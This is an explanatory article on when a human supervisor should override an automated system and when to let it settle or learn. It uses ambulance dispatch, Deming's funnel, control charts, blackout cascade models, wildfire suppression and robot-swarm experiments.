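# When to correct an automated system and when to let it settle or learn

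## What does it mean to tolerate a worse automated decision?

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a human used to do. In most cases, a person still watches the system and can change what it does. Eventually that person sees a decision that looks worse than the one they would have made. Changing it may help immediately, but it may also disturb a system that is still adjusting, hide the result of a useful trial, or teach a learning system the wrong lesson. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics, operations research and machine learning have studied when a person should step in and when it is better to hold back.

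Suppose an ambulance dispatcher gets a call from a street five minutes from the north station, where one ambulance is idle. The scheduling software instead assigns an ambulance from the south station, which is eleven minutes away. Either crew would arrive within the service's twelve-minute target. The dispatcher has a few seconds to accept the longer trip or send the nearer crew.

Her instinct to send the nearer crew matches the most popular rule in the research literature among dispatch rules that ignore later consequences, which is to send the closest available ambulance, according to *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026). The longer trip is a locally worse outcome, meaning a result that is worse for one decision, place or moment, whatever its effect on the whole system over time. Tolerating it means letting it stand when one could have changed it.

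### The dispatcher as supervisor

The dispatcher's job is a case of supervisory control, in which automation does the moment-to-moment work and a human sets goals, monitors and steps in. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, compares the supervisor to a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions. In its five-step cycle, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it with small adjustments, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better.

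An intervention is any human action that changes what a running automated system does, from changing its goal to stopping it completely. An override is an intervention in which a human replaces or blocks one particular decision. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, reserves "intervention" for temporary changes, after which the automation takes over again, and calls a lasting change to the system a reconfiguration. Distinguishing temporary from lasting changes is useful even under the broader definition, because it separates sending the north crew tonight from rewriting the rule that chose the south crew.

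One decision can be a poor guide to how a whole system behaves. A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so nobody can infer the behaviour of the whole from any single part. A city's ambulance service is an example, since crews, hospitals and traffic all respond to each other. Self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions without a central controller. If every idle crew drove towards the nearest district without an ambulance, the fleet would spread across the city without anyone planning it. A person watching one crew leave a busy station might well think it was making a mistake.

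### Where on the scale an override is possible

How much freedom the dispatcher has depends on how the designers divided the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale for this division that the field still uses. The table groups the levels from the version in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) and applies them to the ambulance.

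| Levels | What the automation does | What the dispatcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Chooses the ambulance herself, so there is nothing to override |
| 2–4 | Lists every option, narrows the list, or suggests one ambulance | Chooses herself, with or without the suggestion |
| 5 | Sends the suggested ambulance if she approves | Blocks the choice by withholding approval |
| 6 | Sends it unless she vetoes in time | Overrides before the clock runs out |
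| 7 | Sends it, then always informs her | Recalls the crew and sends another |
| 8–9 | Sends it, and informs her only on request (8) or only when the system itself selects the event for reporting (9) | Recalls the crew, if she finds out |
| 10 | Decides everything and takes no input from her | Cannot override |

The dispatcher in the example works at level 6. At level 7 and above, a person can override the system only if the action can be undone, and undoing it has drawbacks. For example, a crew that turns back after three minutes has lost that time.

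The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to putting all this on one line, because the line implies that more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes his two-dimensional scheme, in which designers can often have a good deal of both. The scheduler could choose every ambulance and still show its reasons and let people veto its choices. Shneiderman also warns of the dangers of both over-automation and over-control.

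Dekker and Woods point out a more practical gap in the ten levels, which leave open how a person should decide whether and when to step in. They separate an anomaly, which is process behaviour that departs from standard or expectation, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the situation is not handling it well. The eleven-minute trip is plainly an anomaly. Whether it is also an exception depends on why the scheduler chose it, and at least six explanations fit what the dispatcher sees on her screen.

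### Six explanations for the longer trip

The trip may be long by chance. Suppose the southern crew usually reaches this street in four minutes by the ring road, but tonight a lorry has broken down on that road. The rule that picked the crew works well on average but gave a bad result this time. If the dispatcher can see the lorry and the scheduler has no data on it, she has good reason to redirect this one crew. She should not change the rule because of it, since adjusting a process in response to variation that the adjustment cannot remove (overcorrection) tends to add variation.

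Some ambulances would arrive late under any dispatch rule. *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services* (Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei, 2016) used a simplified model of a large Dutch ambulance provider to calculate the best possible dispatch decisions if every call were known in advance. Even with those decisions, about 1.5% of arrivals were late, compared with about 3.5% from always sending the closest idle ambulance. So a late arrival is weak evidence of a bad dispatch decision.

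Another possibility is that the scheduler has not finished. In this case, a motorway crash has just taken three ambulances and the software is still reassigning the rest. It has chosen the southern crew provisionally and will change that choice in twenty seconds, when a nearer crew leaves the hospital. If the operator forced a swap now, the software would have to start again from a new position. Robotics researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" when a system performs better if the operator delays the next command.

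"It is still settling" can become an excuse for almost any fault. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks, where supervisors of newly installed process control could see little of what the automation was doing. They did not know how a manual correction would interfere with the automatic one, and they frequently left faults to escalate. Waiting for a system to settle therefore needs a time limit, which should be short for an ambulance.

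The scheduler could also be choosing the longer trip as a trial. A bridge has opened between the south station and the caller's district, and the scheduler has almost no travel times for it. Sending a crew across will supply one. This is called exploration, which means choosing an option that currently looks worse to find out how good it is. If the dispatcher overrides the choice, the travel time stays unknown. Herrmann describes a person running a similar experiment on a machine. A plant operator receives an alert that a pump needs replacing and ignores it to find out whether the prediction is right. She may have a spare pump ready, so a failure would do less harm. The ambulance trial also limits the risk, since both crews would meet the target, but six extra minutes may be far too long for a patient in cardiac arrest.

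The scheduler may also be serving a plan for the whole city. *Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) describes a dispatch rule called DMEXCLP. Among the ambulances that can arrive within the target time, the rule selects the one whose absence would least reduce the fleet's coverage of the city. Coverage is measured using a model that Mark Daskin proposed in 1983. If each ambulance is busy a fraction *q* of the time, independently of the others, then *k* ambulances within reach of a district with a share *d* of demand provide coverage of *d*(1 − *q*^*k*). Removing one reduces coverage by *d*(1 − *q*)*q*^(*k*−1).

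Let *q* be 0.3. The north district has 30% of the demand and one ambulance, so sending it loses 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The south district has 40% of the demand and three ambulances, so sending one loses 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.09, or about 0.025. Sending the nearer ambulance, from the north, loses roughly eight times as much coverage as sending the farther one, and the dispatcher's screen may not show the difference.

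Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, tested such a heuristic in a simulation of a large Dutch region. It cut the fraction of late arrivals by 18% compared with sending the closest idle ambulance, but it also raised the average response time by 37%, so they do not claim it is preferable in practice. In the benchmark study, DMEXCLP reduced late arrivals from 3.5% to 2.6%, which is close to half the gap to perfect foresight. Similarly, *Dispatching Fire Trucks under Stochastic Driving Times* (2019) finds that sending the closest trucks can fall short of the best policy by up to 50% in some cases.

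All of these results come from models, and they depend on what the planners chose to count. A twelve-minute target counts responses of five and eleven minutes as equally good, though few patients would consider them equal. *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a simulation by Bandara and colleagues that aimed at patient survival instead, and the closest unit was still not always the best one to send. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* reviews a compromise studied by Li and Saydam, in which the closest ambulance goes to urgent calls and the least busy one within a set radius goes to the others. A dispatcher who overrides only for the most urgent calls would follow much the same policy.

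Under a city-wide plan, the dispatcher is right that this caller waits longer. In another case she may be wrong even about that, perhaps because the north ambulance has a flat tyre that the crew has reported but her map does not yet show. Sheridan and Hennessy regard such gaps as normal in supervisory control, since a supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full information. Better automation does not necessarily help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates the irony of automation, an old finding that the more capable a system is, the harder it becomes for a person to intervene reliably, because automation leaves people least prepared for rare and difficult cases. An overseer who is out of practice will override some good decisions and let some terrible ones pass.

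Finally, the decision may simply be bad. The north crew forgot to report that they were free, so the scheduler counts an idle ambulance as busy. The longer trip serves no wider plan and no trial is under way, so the patient waits six extra minutes for nothing. The dispatcher should override the decision, and someone should fix the reporting. Herrmann thinks that if people must routinely intervene, the system should be reconfigured or replaced.

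Bad automated decisions seem most likely in unusual situations. Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief in 1984 that humans were far better than computers at optimising in unusual circumstances. That comparison is too old to rely on now, but designers still struggle to specify what a system should aim for in such situations, which was one of the reasons for the belief.

### Systems that settle and systems that learn

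Waiting has similar drawbacks in all six stories, but its possible benefits depend on whether the system retains anything from one run to the next. A settling system moves from a disturbed state to a steady one within a single run and retains nothing afterwards. For example, a scheduler might reshuffle its assignments after a crash but begin every shift with the same settings. A learning system changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and carries the changed policy into the next run. If the same calls came in tomorrow, with the same crews in the same places, tonight's events could change a learning system's choices but not a settling system's.

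Tolerating a worse decision from a settling system is worthwhile only if the benefit comes before the run ends. The dispatcher accepts a slower arrival now because she expects the fleet to be in better order within the hour. If it isn't, the delay has brought no benefit. With DMEXCLP the benefit must also come soon, although the method neither settles nor learns. It calculates afresh at every call, and any benefit from the longer trip comes from the calls that follow soon after.

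A learning system can make up for a worse decision over a much longer period. Suppose trying the new bridge adds three minutes to one trip, and the scheduler discovers a route that saves twenty seconds on each later trip. Nine trips recover the lost time, and every trip after that is a net saving. If the bridge had only a one-in-four chance of being faster, the expected saving is five seconds a trip, so it takes thirty-six later trips to justify the trial. In general, a trial is worth tolerating when its loss, *c*, is less than *p* × *g* × *N*, where *p* is the chance of finding an improvement, *g* is the gain each time the system uses it, and *N* is the number of times it will. For a system that retains nothing, *N* is zero once the run is over.

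A system that learned its policy in training may not keep learning in use. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) presents a learned policy that moves ambulances in anticipation of calls and shortens response times, especially in quiet districts. If developers freeze such a policy after training, a longer trip tonight will not improve it, however good the training was. The overseer needs to know whether the system will receive the outcome of this decision and change because of it. A system that does change can still keep a bad habit as readily as a good one if its feedback does not mark the habit as bad.

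A settling system has no memory, but people can learn from its decisions and adjust it. Herrmann's plant operator learns how far to trust the pump alerts, and she can raise the threshold that triggers them. The dispatcher can time the crossing of the new bridge herself and ask an engineer to correct the travel-time table, so that the scheduler chooses better tomorrow.

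## Can correcting every error make a system worse?

An engineer can also correct the travel-time table too often. Suppose crossings of the new bridge average nine minutes, as the table already says. One crew takes eleven minutes because of red lights, so the engineer changes the entry to eleven. The next crew takes eight, so the new entry is off by three minutes when the old one would have been off by one. If he keeps replacing the entry with the latest crossing time, the table's predictions will be worse than if he had left it at nine.

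### Deming's funnel

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this problem with a marble and a funnel. SPC for Excel's *variation and funnel experiment* describes how a person drops a marble through the funnel at a target on a level surface, marks where it comes to rest, and repeats this at least 50 times under each of four rules. Under the first rule, the funnel stays over the target. Under the second, if the marble stops a distance *z* from the target, the person moves the funnel by −*z* from its last position.

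A short calculation shows what is wrong with the second rule. Let *f* be the distance of the funnel from the target and *e* the random scatter of one drop. The scatter averages zero, has variance *s*² and is independent of every other drop. The marble lands at *y* = *f* + *e*. If the funnel stays on target, *f* is zero and the variance of the landing point is *s*².

Under the second rule, the person subtracts the whole error from the setting. The new setting is *f* − (*f* + *e*), which is −*e*. The next marble lands at *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t*−1), its own scatter minus the scatter of the previous drop. Because the two scatters are independent, their variances add, and the landing point has a variance of 2*s*². The scatter of one drop would not affect the next if the person left the funnel alone, so moving the funnel to correct for it only adds a second source of variation.

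Popular accounts disagree about how much correcting every error increases variation. Cleary, writing in *Quality Digest*, puts the increase at about 50%, while Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* says that the variation doubles. The variance does double, but the standard deviation, which is its square root and measures the typical size of a miss, rises by 41%, closer to Cleary's figure.

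A more cautious person might correct only a fraction *g* of each error, making the new setting (1 − *g*)*f* − *ge*. After many drops, the variance of the setting, *F*, stops changing. It then satisfies *F* = (1 − *g*)²*F* + *g*²*s*², which gives *F* = *gs*²/(2 − *g*). Adding the scatter of the drop itself gives a total variance of 2*s*²/(2 − *g*). Correcting a fifth of each error gives 1.11*s*², and correcting half gives 1.33*s*². Correcting more than the whole error is worse still, giving 4*s*² at one and a half times the error and a variance that grows without limit at twice the error. If the process is steady and already on target, correcting any fraction of the error increases the variance.

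The person may not know whether the funnel is on target. For a steady process, the best approach is to drop several marbles without touching the funnel, average where they land, and move the funnel once to bring that average onto the target. After *n* drops, this leaves a variance of *s*²(1 + 1/*n*). With 25 drops, that is only 4% more than with a perfectly aimed funnel, and it stays there if the person then leaves the funnel alone.

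All of this applies to changes that carry over to later decisions, such as retuning the scheduler. Redirecting a single ambulance leaves the scheduler's settings as they were. But if the scheduler treats each override as feedback and adjusts its settings in response, then each override also has the effect of moving the funnel.

### When the target moves

Most real processes change over time. Traffic on the new bridge will grow, roadworks will come and go, and an entry that was right in spring may be wrong by autumn. Suppose the true average changes between trips by a random amount with variance *v*. If the engineer leaves the table alone, the variance of its error grows with every trip, reaching *s*² + *tv* after *t* trips.

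If he corrects a fraction *g* of each error instead, the variance of the setting satisfies *F* = (1 − *g*)²*F* + *g*²*s*² + *v*. Solving for *F* and adding the noise of the trip itself gives a total variance of 2*s*²/(2 − *g*) + *v*/(*g*(2 − *g*)). The first term is the noise from the funnel calculation, which grows with *g*. The second is drift he has not yet corrected, which shrinks as *g* rises towards one. The total is smallest when *g*²/(1 − *g*) = *v*/*s*², so the best fraction depends only on the size of the drift relative to the noise.

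| Drift relative to noise (*v*/*s*²) | Best fraction to correct | Variance at the best fraction | Variance when correcting in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00*s*² | 2.00*s*² |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.11*s*² | 2.01*s*² |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.25*s*² | 2.05*s*² |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00*s*² | 2.50*s*² |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.62*s*² | 3.00*s*² |
| 10 | 0.92 | 11.92*s*² | 12.00*s*² |

When the drift is ten times the noise, correcting every error in full is almost ideal. When it is a twentieth of the noise, the engineer should correct about a fifth of each error. Even then, doing nothing is reasonable for a short while. For about five trips, an uncorrected table that starts out right is more accurate than one corrected by the best rule, and for about twenty trips it is more accurate than one corrected in full.

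The calculation assumes that the drift is equally likely to go either way. If crossings instead get slower by a fixed amount *m* each time, correcting a fraction *g* of each error leaves the table lagging by *m*/*g*. If *g* is a fifth, the table would always be five trips' worth of slowing behind. An engineer who knows about a trend should build it into the table.

### Telling noise from a real change

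The engineer usually does not know how much of an error is noise. The control chart is a simple tool for judging this. Walter Shewhart proposed it in a 1924 internal memo at Bell Labs, after the company's engineers had noticed that continually adjusting a process in response to defects increased variation and lowered quality. He separated variation that is always present in a process from variation with a new and specific source. Quality engineers now attribute the first to common causes and the second to special causes.

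To make a chart, an engineer plots each measurement in order, draws a centre line at the average, and draws limits three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation should come from common-cause variation only. While the points fall inside the limits and show no pattern, the engineer leaves the settings alone. When a point falls outside, the engineer looks for a cause and removes it if it is harmful. Unlike someone following the second funnel rule, the engineer does not base the size of the adjustment on the size of the miss.

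If the measurements follow a normal distribution, an unchanged process will still produce a point outside limits set at three standard deviations about once in 370. Limits this wide keep false alarms rare, but they make the chart slow to detect small changes. If the average shifts by three standard deviations, half of the new points fall outside the limits, and the alarm comes after two points on average. If it shifts by one standard deviation, the alarm takes about 44 points on average. Limits at two standard deviations would detect that shift sooner but would raise a false alarm about once in 22 points.

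Engineers often add a rule about runs, such as treating seven points in a row on one side of the centre line as a signal. Recommended run lengths range from six to nine. Choosing the number before looking at the data matters more than which number is chosen, because someone who picks a rule afterwards can find a pattern in almost any data. Other charts combine each new point with earlier ones and are better at detecting small shifts.

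A control chart suits a process that mostly stays stable and occasionally jumps. If the process drifts a little all the time, waiting for an alarm lets the error build up, and small regular corrections will work better.

Control limits are also different from targets. The ambulance service's target is twelve minutes, but suppose its arrival times ordinarily range from three to fourteen. A thirteen-minute arrival then misses the target but does not indicate that anything has changed. If the service finds that range unacceptable, it needs more crews or a better dispatch rule, which it will not get by adjusting the scheduler after each late arrival.

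Deming defended a threshold of three standard deviations as an economical compromise between two mistakes: treating noise as a change and treating a change as noise. The right compromise depends on how much harm each mistake does. An ambulance service loses little by investigating a false alarm, but a patient could die if it misses a real fault. It therefore has good reason to investigate more readily than a factory would, but much less reason to change its settings more readily.

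### Corrections that arrive late

So far, each correction has taken effect before the next reading. In many systems corrections take longer, and then correcting even an error measured without noise can make the system worse.

Suppose a machine paints metal sheet and a gauge further down the line measures the paint's thickness once a minute. A change to the machine's thickness setting takes two minutes to show up at the gauge. The paint is 10 microns too thick, so the operator turns the setting down by 10. A minute later the gauge still reads 10 too thick, because the thinner paint has not reached it, and the operator turns the setting down by another 10. The next reading shows no error, but the one after that is 10 microns too thin. If the operator keeps correcting the full error at every reading, the errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, then repeat forever. With a delay of three minutes, the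 swings grow, and the paint is 40 microns too thick by the tenth minute.

The operator is correcting the same error more than once, so smaller corrections help. With a delay of two readings, the swings die out if the operator corrects less than the whole error, and the paint never overshoots if the operator corrects a quarter or less. With a delay of three readings, those limits fall to 0.62 and 0.15 of the error. With a delay of six, correcting more than about 0.28 of the error makes the swings grow. Delay can therefore rule out the correction needed to keep up with drift. Correcting half of each error suits a process whose drift is half its noise if corrections work at once, but with a delay of six readings it would make the swings grow.

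Keeping track of corrections that have not yet taken effect often works better. An operator who remembers turning the setting down by 10 a minute ago knows that the second reading of 10 is not a new error, and leaves the dial alone.

People find this surprisingly hard, even in a game. Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied players of the beer distribution game, a board game in which four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. Orders take time to reach that player, and the beer takes further weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs the team $0.50 a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs $1.00. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the game ends in week 36. The players do not know this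 in advance, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Sterman analysed eleven games with 44 players. The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule could have achieved. Customer demand had risen by only four cases a week, but the highest weekly order averaged 15 cases among retailers and 32 among factories. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to the players' decisions and found that they gave beer on order only about a third of the weight they gave beer in stock. Like the operator at the paint gauge, they saw a shortage, ordered to fill it, and ordered again while the first delivery was still on its way.

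The game involves no automation, and the players had little information about each other. A supervisor with a good display of pending changes might do much better. The result is most relevant to a supervisor who changes an automated system's goals, sees no effect and changes them again. A similar problem can occur with robot swarms, because a second command can reach them before they have settled after the first.

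### Small failures and large blackouts

The paint machine and the beer game keep the same rules however badly people run them. In other systems, corrections eventually change what the system can withstand. Researchers have worked this out in some detail for electricity grids.

When a power line fails, its electricity flows through other lines, which may then overload and fail too. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes a deliberately simple model of such a cascade. It has 1,000 identical components with random starting loads, and each failure adds a small fixed load to all the others. When the average starting load is 60% of a component's limit, each failure causes about 0.5 more on average, so cascades die out. At 80%, each failure causes about one more, and cascades of almost any size become possible. At 90%, each causes about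 two more, and all 1,000 components have an 80% chance of failing together in one cascade.

Dobson and colleagues argue that power grids tend to drift towards the 80% mark, which physicists call a critical point, even though operators would presumably want to stay well below it. Demand for electricity has historically grown by about 2% a year, which uses up spare capacity. Blackouts have the opposite effect, because engineers respond by adding capacity and improving procedures. A strong grid has few blackouts and so gets few upgrades, until demand catches up and blackouts prompt more.

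Their OPA model combines these two forces. In the fast part, a random line fails and a program rearranges generation to meet demand while avoiding cuts to customers. Any line overloaded in the process then fails with a fixed probability, and the program runs again until the failures stop. In the slow part, demand rises slightly each time, the lines involved in a blackout get slightly more capacity, and generating capacity grows when its margin becomes too thin. The average load on the lines settles at roughly 70% of their limits, and the distribution of blackout sizes resembles the North American record.

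The researchers then changed the simulation so that operators on a standard test network with 118 connection points prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small failures became rarer, but after the grid had adjusted to the change, large blackouts were more common than before.

The likely explanation is that the small failures had been prompting upgrades. Without those failures, demand kept rising while fewer lines gained capacity, so the grid ran closer to its limits. When a disturbance overloaded ten or more lines, the protection no longer applied, and the cascade could spread further because more lines were already close to overloading.

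This trade is bad if large blackouts cause much of the total harm. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, estimated from historical data for the western grid that large blackouts pose a greater risk than medium-sized ones. Blackouts become less frequent as they get larger, but not by enough to offset the extra damage.

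The suppression result comes from a model, OPA, which leaves out the timing of events and many of the ways real failures spread, and never adds a new line to the network. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to the balance their argument requires. The blackout record also has a rival explanation. Stubna and Fowler, whose work Dobson and colleagues review, reproduced the same pattern of blackout sizes by assuming that engineers place limited protective resources as well as they can, without any drift towards a critical point.

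In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues applied the model to a far more detailed representation of the western grid. That makes OPA more credible as a description of blackouts, but a model can match the record of blackouts and still be wrong about what would happen if operators suppressed the small ones. Dobson and colleagues say some preventive measures would reduce blackouts of every size while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged, so they don't claim that prevention always backfires.

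### What fire suppression leaves behind

Forest managers similarly worry that putting out small fires lets brush and dead wood build up, which makes later fires harder to stop. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression paradox and set it aside to study another effect, which they call the suppression bias. Crews can easily put out mild fires but can do almost nothing about the most intense ones, so the fires that remain are the worst ones, even if no extra fuel has built up.

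In one study, researchers simulated fires under identical weather, terrain and fuel, changing only how hard crews fought them. Each set of simulations covered five million fires. Under maximum suppression, crews reached a fire within an hour but had no effect on it above a certain intensity. The average share of a fire that burned at high severity was more than double that without suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from zero to three, about as much as a century of climate change would add in the model. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression.

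Maximum suppression raised the average severity of fires, but it also reduced the total area burned. If nine fires have severity one and a tenth has severity three, the average is 1.2. Putting out eight of the mild fires raises the average to 2.0, although no fire has become worse. Each fire in the simulation is independent of earlier fires, so the rise in average severity comes from this kind of selection. Kreider and colleagues think that fuel build-up would make matters worse, but they did not test this in their model.

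People can misread an automated system's results in the same way. If dispatchers override all the small mistakes, the mistakes that still reach patients will be worse on average, and a manager who looks only at the average could conclude that the overrides cause harm. The manager should compare the total harm with and without the overrides.

Kreider and colleagues also modeled the opposite approach, in which crews let low-intensity fires burn and concentrate on the intense ones. The share of each fire that burned at high severity was about 15% to 17% lower than with no suppression. They admit that this is not always practical or safe, particularly near houses. This approach is perhaps the closest thing in these models to an overseer who tolerates minor errors to concentrate on serious ones.

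Suppression does better in other simulations. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, which models Mediterranean landscapes, finds that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%. Large fires also made up a smaller share of the burned area, whereas in the model by Kreider and colleagues the largest fires made up a much greater share. The effect of suppression seems to depend heavily on whether crews can stop a fire that is already dangerous.

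### Would an automated system behave like a grid?

The results for grids and forests are suggestive, but they apply to an automated decision system only if it shares the assumptions behind them. The table compares the main assumptions with the ambulance service.

| What the model assumes | What would have to be true of the ambulance service |
|---|---|
| Demand on the grid keeps growing and uses up spare capacity | Calls increase, or managers cut crews, for as long as the service seems to cope |
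| The grid gains line capacity only after a blackout, on the lines involved | Managers add crews or repair the scheduler only after patients have visibly waited too long |
| Operators can stop small cascades but not large ones | Dispatchers can fix a few bad assignments an hour by hand, but not a hundred |
| One failure puts more load on the remaining lines | Each ambulance sent to the wrong place leaves others with more calls to cover |
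| Crews can stop mild fires but have almost no effect on the most intense ones | Dispatchers catch the harmless mistakes more often than the dangerous ones |

The first four rows come from the grid model, and a service that matches all of them has reason to worry. Its dispatchers could spend years quietly fixing the schedule while calls increase by 2% a year. Managers would see good response times and add no crews. Then a motorway crash during a flu outbreak would produce more bad assignments than anyone could correct by hand. The last row comes from the wildfire model and describes a different problem, in which the remaining mistakes look worse on average even if nothing has deteriorated.

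Many automated systems do not fit the grid model. If the workload is steady, or if a bad decision has no effect on the next one, suppressing small errors does not lead to a larger one. For example, if a spam filter occasionally misfiles a newsletter, moving it back to the inbox is unlikely to cause a cascade of errors.

The second row is also the easiest to change. In the simulated grid, preventing a small failure prevents the upgrade that would have followed it. Dobson and colleagues note that real engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less strongly than to actual blackouts. A dispatcher can send the nearer ambulance and still report the scheduler's choice as a fault. If managers count those reports when deciding how many crews to hire, the dispatcher can get the patient a faster ambulance without preventing the upgrade.

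## How long should an operator wait before redirecting a robot swarm?

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by responding to their neighbours, without a central controller. A person who commands one can make the same mistake as the operator at the paint gauge, and each new command can also undo some of the coordination the robots have built up since the last one.

### Neglect tolerance and neglect benevolence

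Robotics researchers first treated neglect as harmful to robots' performance. Neglect tolerance is how long a system can go without human attention before its performance falls too low. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, who ran a robot under four control systems with different levels of autonomy. The more autonomous the robot was, the longer its operator could neglect it without a serious loss of performance.

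Neglect tolerance also limits how many robots one person can run. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, explains that an operator can attend to other robots while the first one works alone. If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator has time for four others, making five in total. Sycara calls this an upper bound, and it assumes that the robots work independently and that each does worse the longer the operator leaves it.

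A swarm may do better if the operator waits before sending the next command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012).

The same swarm can need time to settle after a command and also drift off course if left too long. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to line up after a command, and wind pushes it off course after two minutes. The operator should send the next command between those times. If the wind pushes it off course after only 20 seconds, there is no good time to send the next command, and the designers need to make the swarm settle faster or hold its course for longer.

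### Why a new command brings the disagreement back

Many swarms coordinate by consensus, in which each robot repeatedly adjusts a value, such as its heading, towards its neighbours' values. In the simulation by Walker and colleagues, the operator broadcasts a heading to every robot, but each robot misjudges which way it is facing, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of them start out more than 90 degrees off. Every two seconds, each robot estimates its neighbours' headings from their movements and adopts the average of those headings and its own. Robots that remain linked through their neighbours eventually all move in the same direction.

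In a small example, nine robots form a ring, and in each round every robot averages its heading with those of its two neighbours. If neighbours err in opposite directions, one round removes most of the disagreement. The disagreement fades much more slowly if the robots on one side of the ring point too far left and those on the other side too far right, because most robots then have neighbours that share their error.

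The disagreement that fades most slowly is a single wave around the ring, in which robot *j* has an error of *a* cos(40°*j*). Its two neighbours' errors add up to 2cos(40°) times its own, so each round of averaging the three errors multiplies the robot's error by (1 + 2cos 40°)/3, or about 0.84. After ten rounds, about 18% of this disagreement remains.

If the wave starts with a peak of 40 degrees, it falls to about 17 degrees after five rounds and 7 degrees after ten. If the operator then orders a turn and the robots misread the new heading as badly as the old one, the peak returns to 40 degrees. The peak averages about 29 degrees when the operator sends a new heading every five rounds, and about 21 degrees when the operator waits ten.

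Waiting lets the robots come to agree, but it does not correct an error they share. If the nine misreadings average 10 degrees to the left, the ring will settle on a heading 10 degrees too far left and stay there. The operator has to correct this error, which is easier to measure once the robots agree.

The right wait also depends on which robots can sense each other. If every robot could sense every other, they would agree after one round. A ring of 40 robots would need about 206 rounds, or nearly seven minutes at two seconds a round, to do what the ring of nine does in ten. Real swarms are harder to predict than either arrangement because robots gain and lose neighbours as they move.

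Designers can shorten the wait by changing how commands spread. Sycara compares two ways of steering a swarm through a leader robot. In one, robots recognise the leader's command and pass it on. In the other, they treat the leader as an ordinary neighbour and average its heading with their other neighbours' headings. In her illustration, passing the command on took 20 iterations, while averaging took 4,000. But averaging tolerates errors better and lets robots adjust more closely to local conditions.

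### Does waiting find more targets?

Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm would miss many. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on spacing rules that pulled distant neighbours together and pushed close ones apart.

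Each participant completed three runs. One had no communication delay, and another had a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, so participants waited 20 seconds to see a command take effect. The remaining run had the same delay, but the display predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per run | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
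| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |

The connectivity score is the second eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which robots are neighbours. It is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups, and a higher score generally means that the robots reach agreement faster. The ring of nine has a score of about 0.47. Each round removes one third of that, or 16%, of the slowest-fading disagreement.

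With the delay, people issued about a third fewer commands, and the swarm was better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, since the robots had more time to stabilise after each command. But participants also found fewer targets, so the result supports waiting only indirectly. It shows that a swarm holds together better when commands are less frequent, but not that waiting helps the operator complete the task.

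The delay made people wait, but it also meant that they saw where the robots had been ten seconds earlier and that their commands took another ten seconds to arrive. At half a metre per second, a robot travels ten metres in those twenty seconds, and it can detect a target only within four metres. The harm from steering with old information could have outweighed any benefit from waiting. A direct test would show everyone the robots' current positions and vary only the time between commands.

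The run with the predictive display comes closer to such a test. People issued about a third fewer commands than they did without any delay, and the number of targets they found did not differ significantly. Commanding less often did not measurably help them. It may have done little harm, but a modest loss could easily go undetected in an experiment with 21 people.

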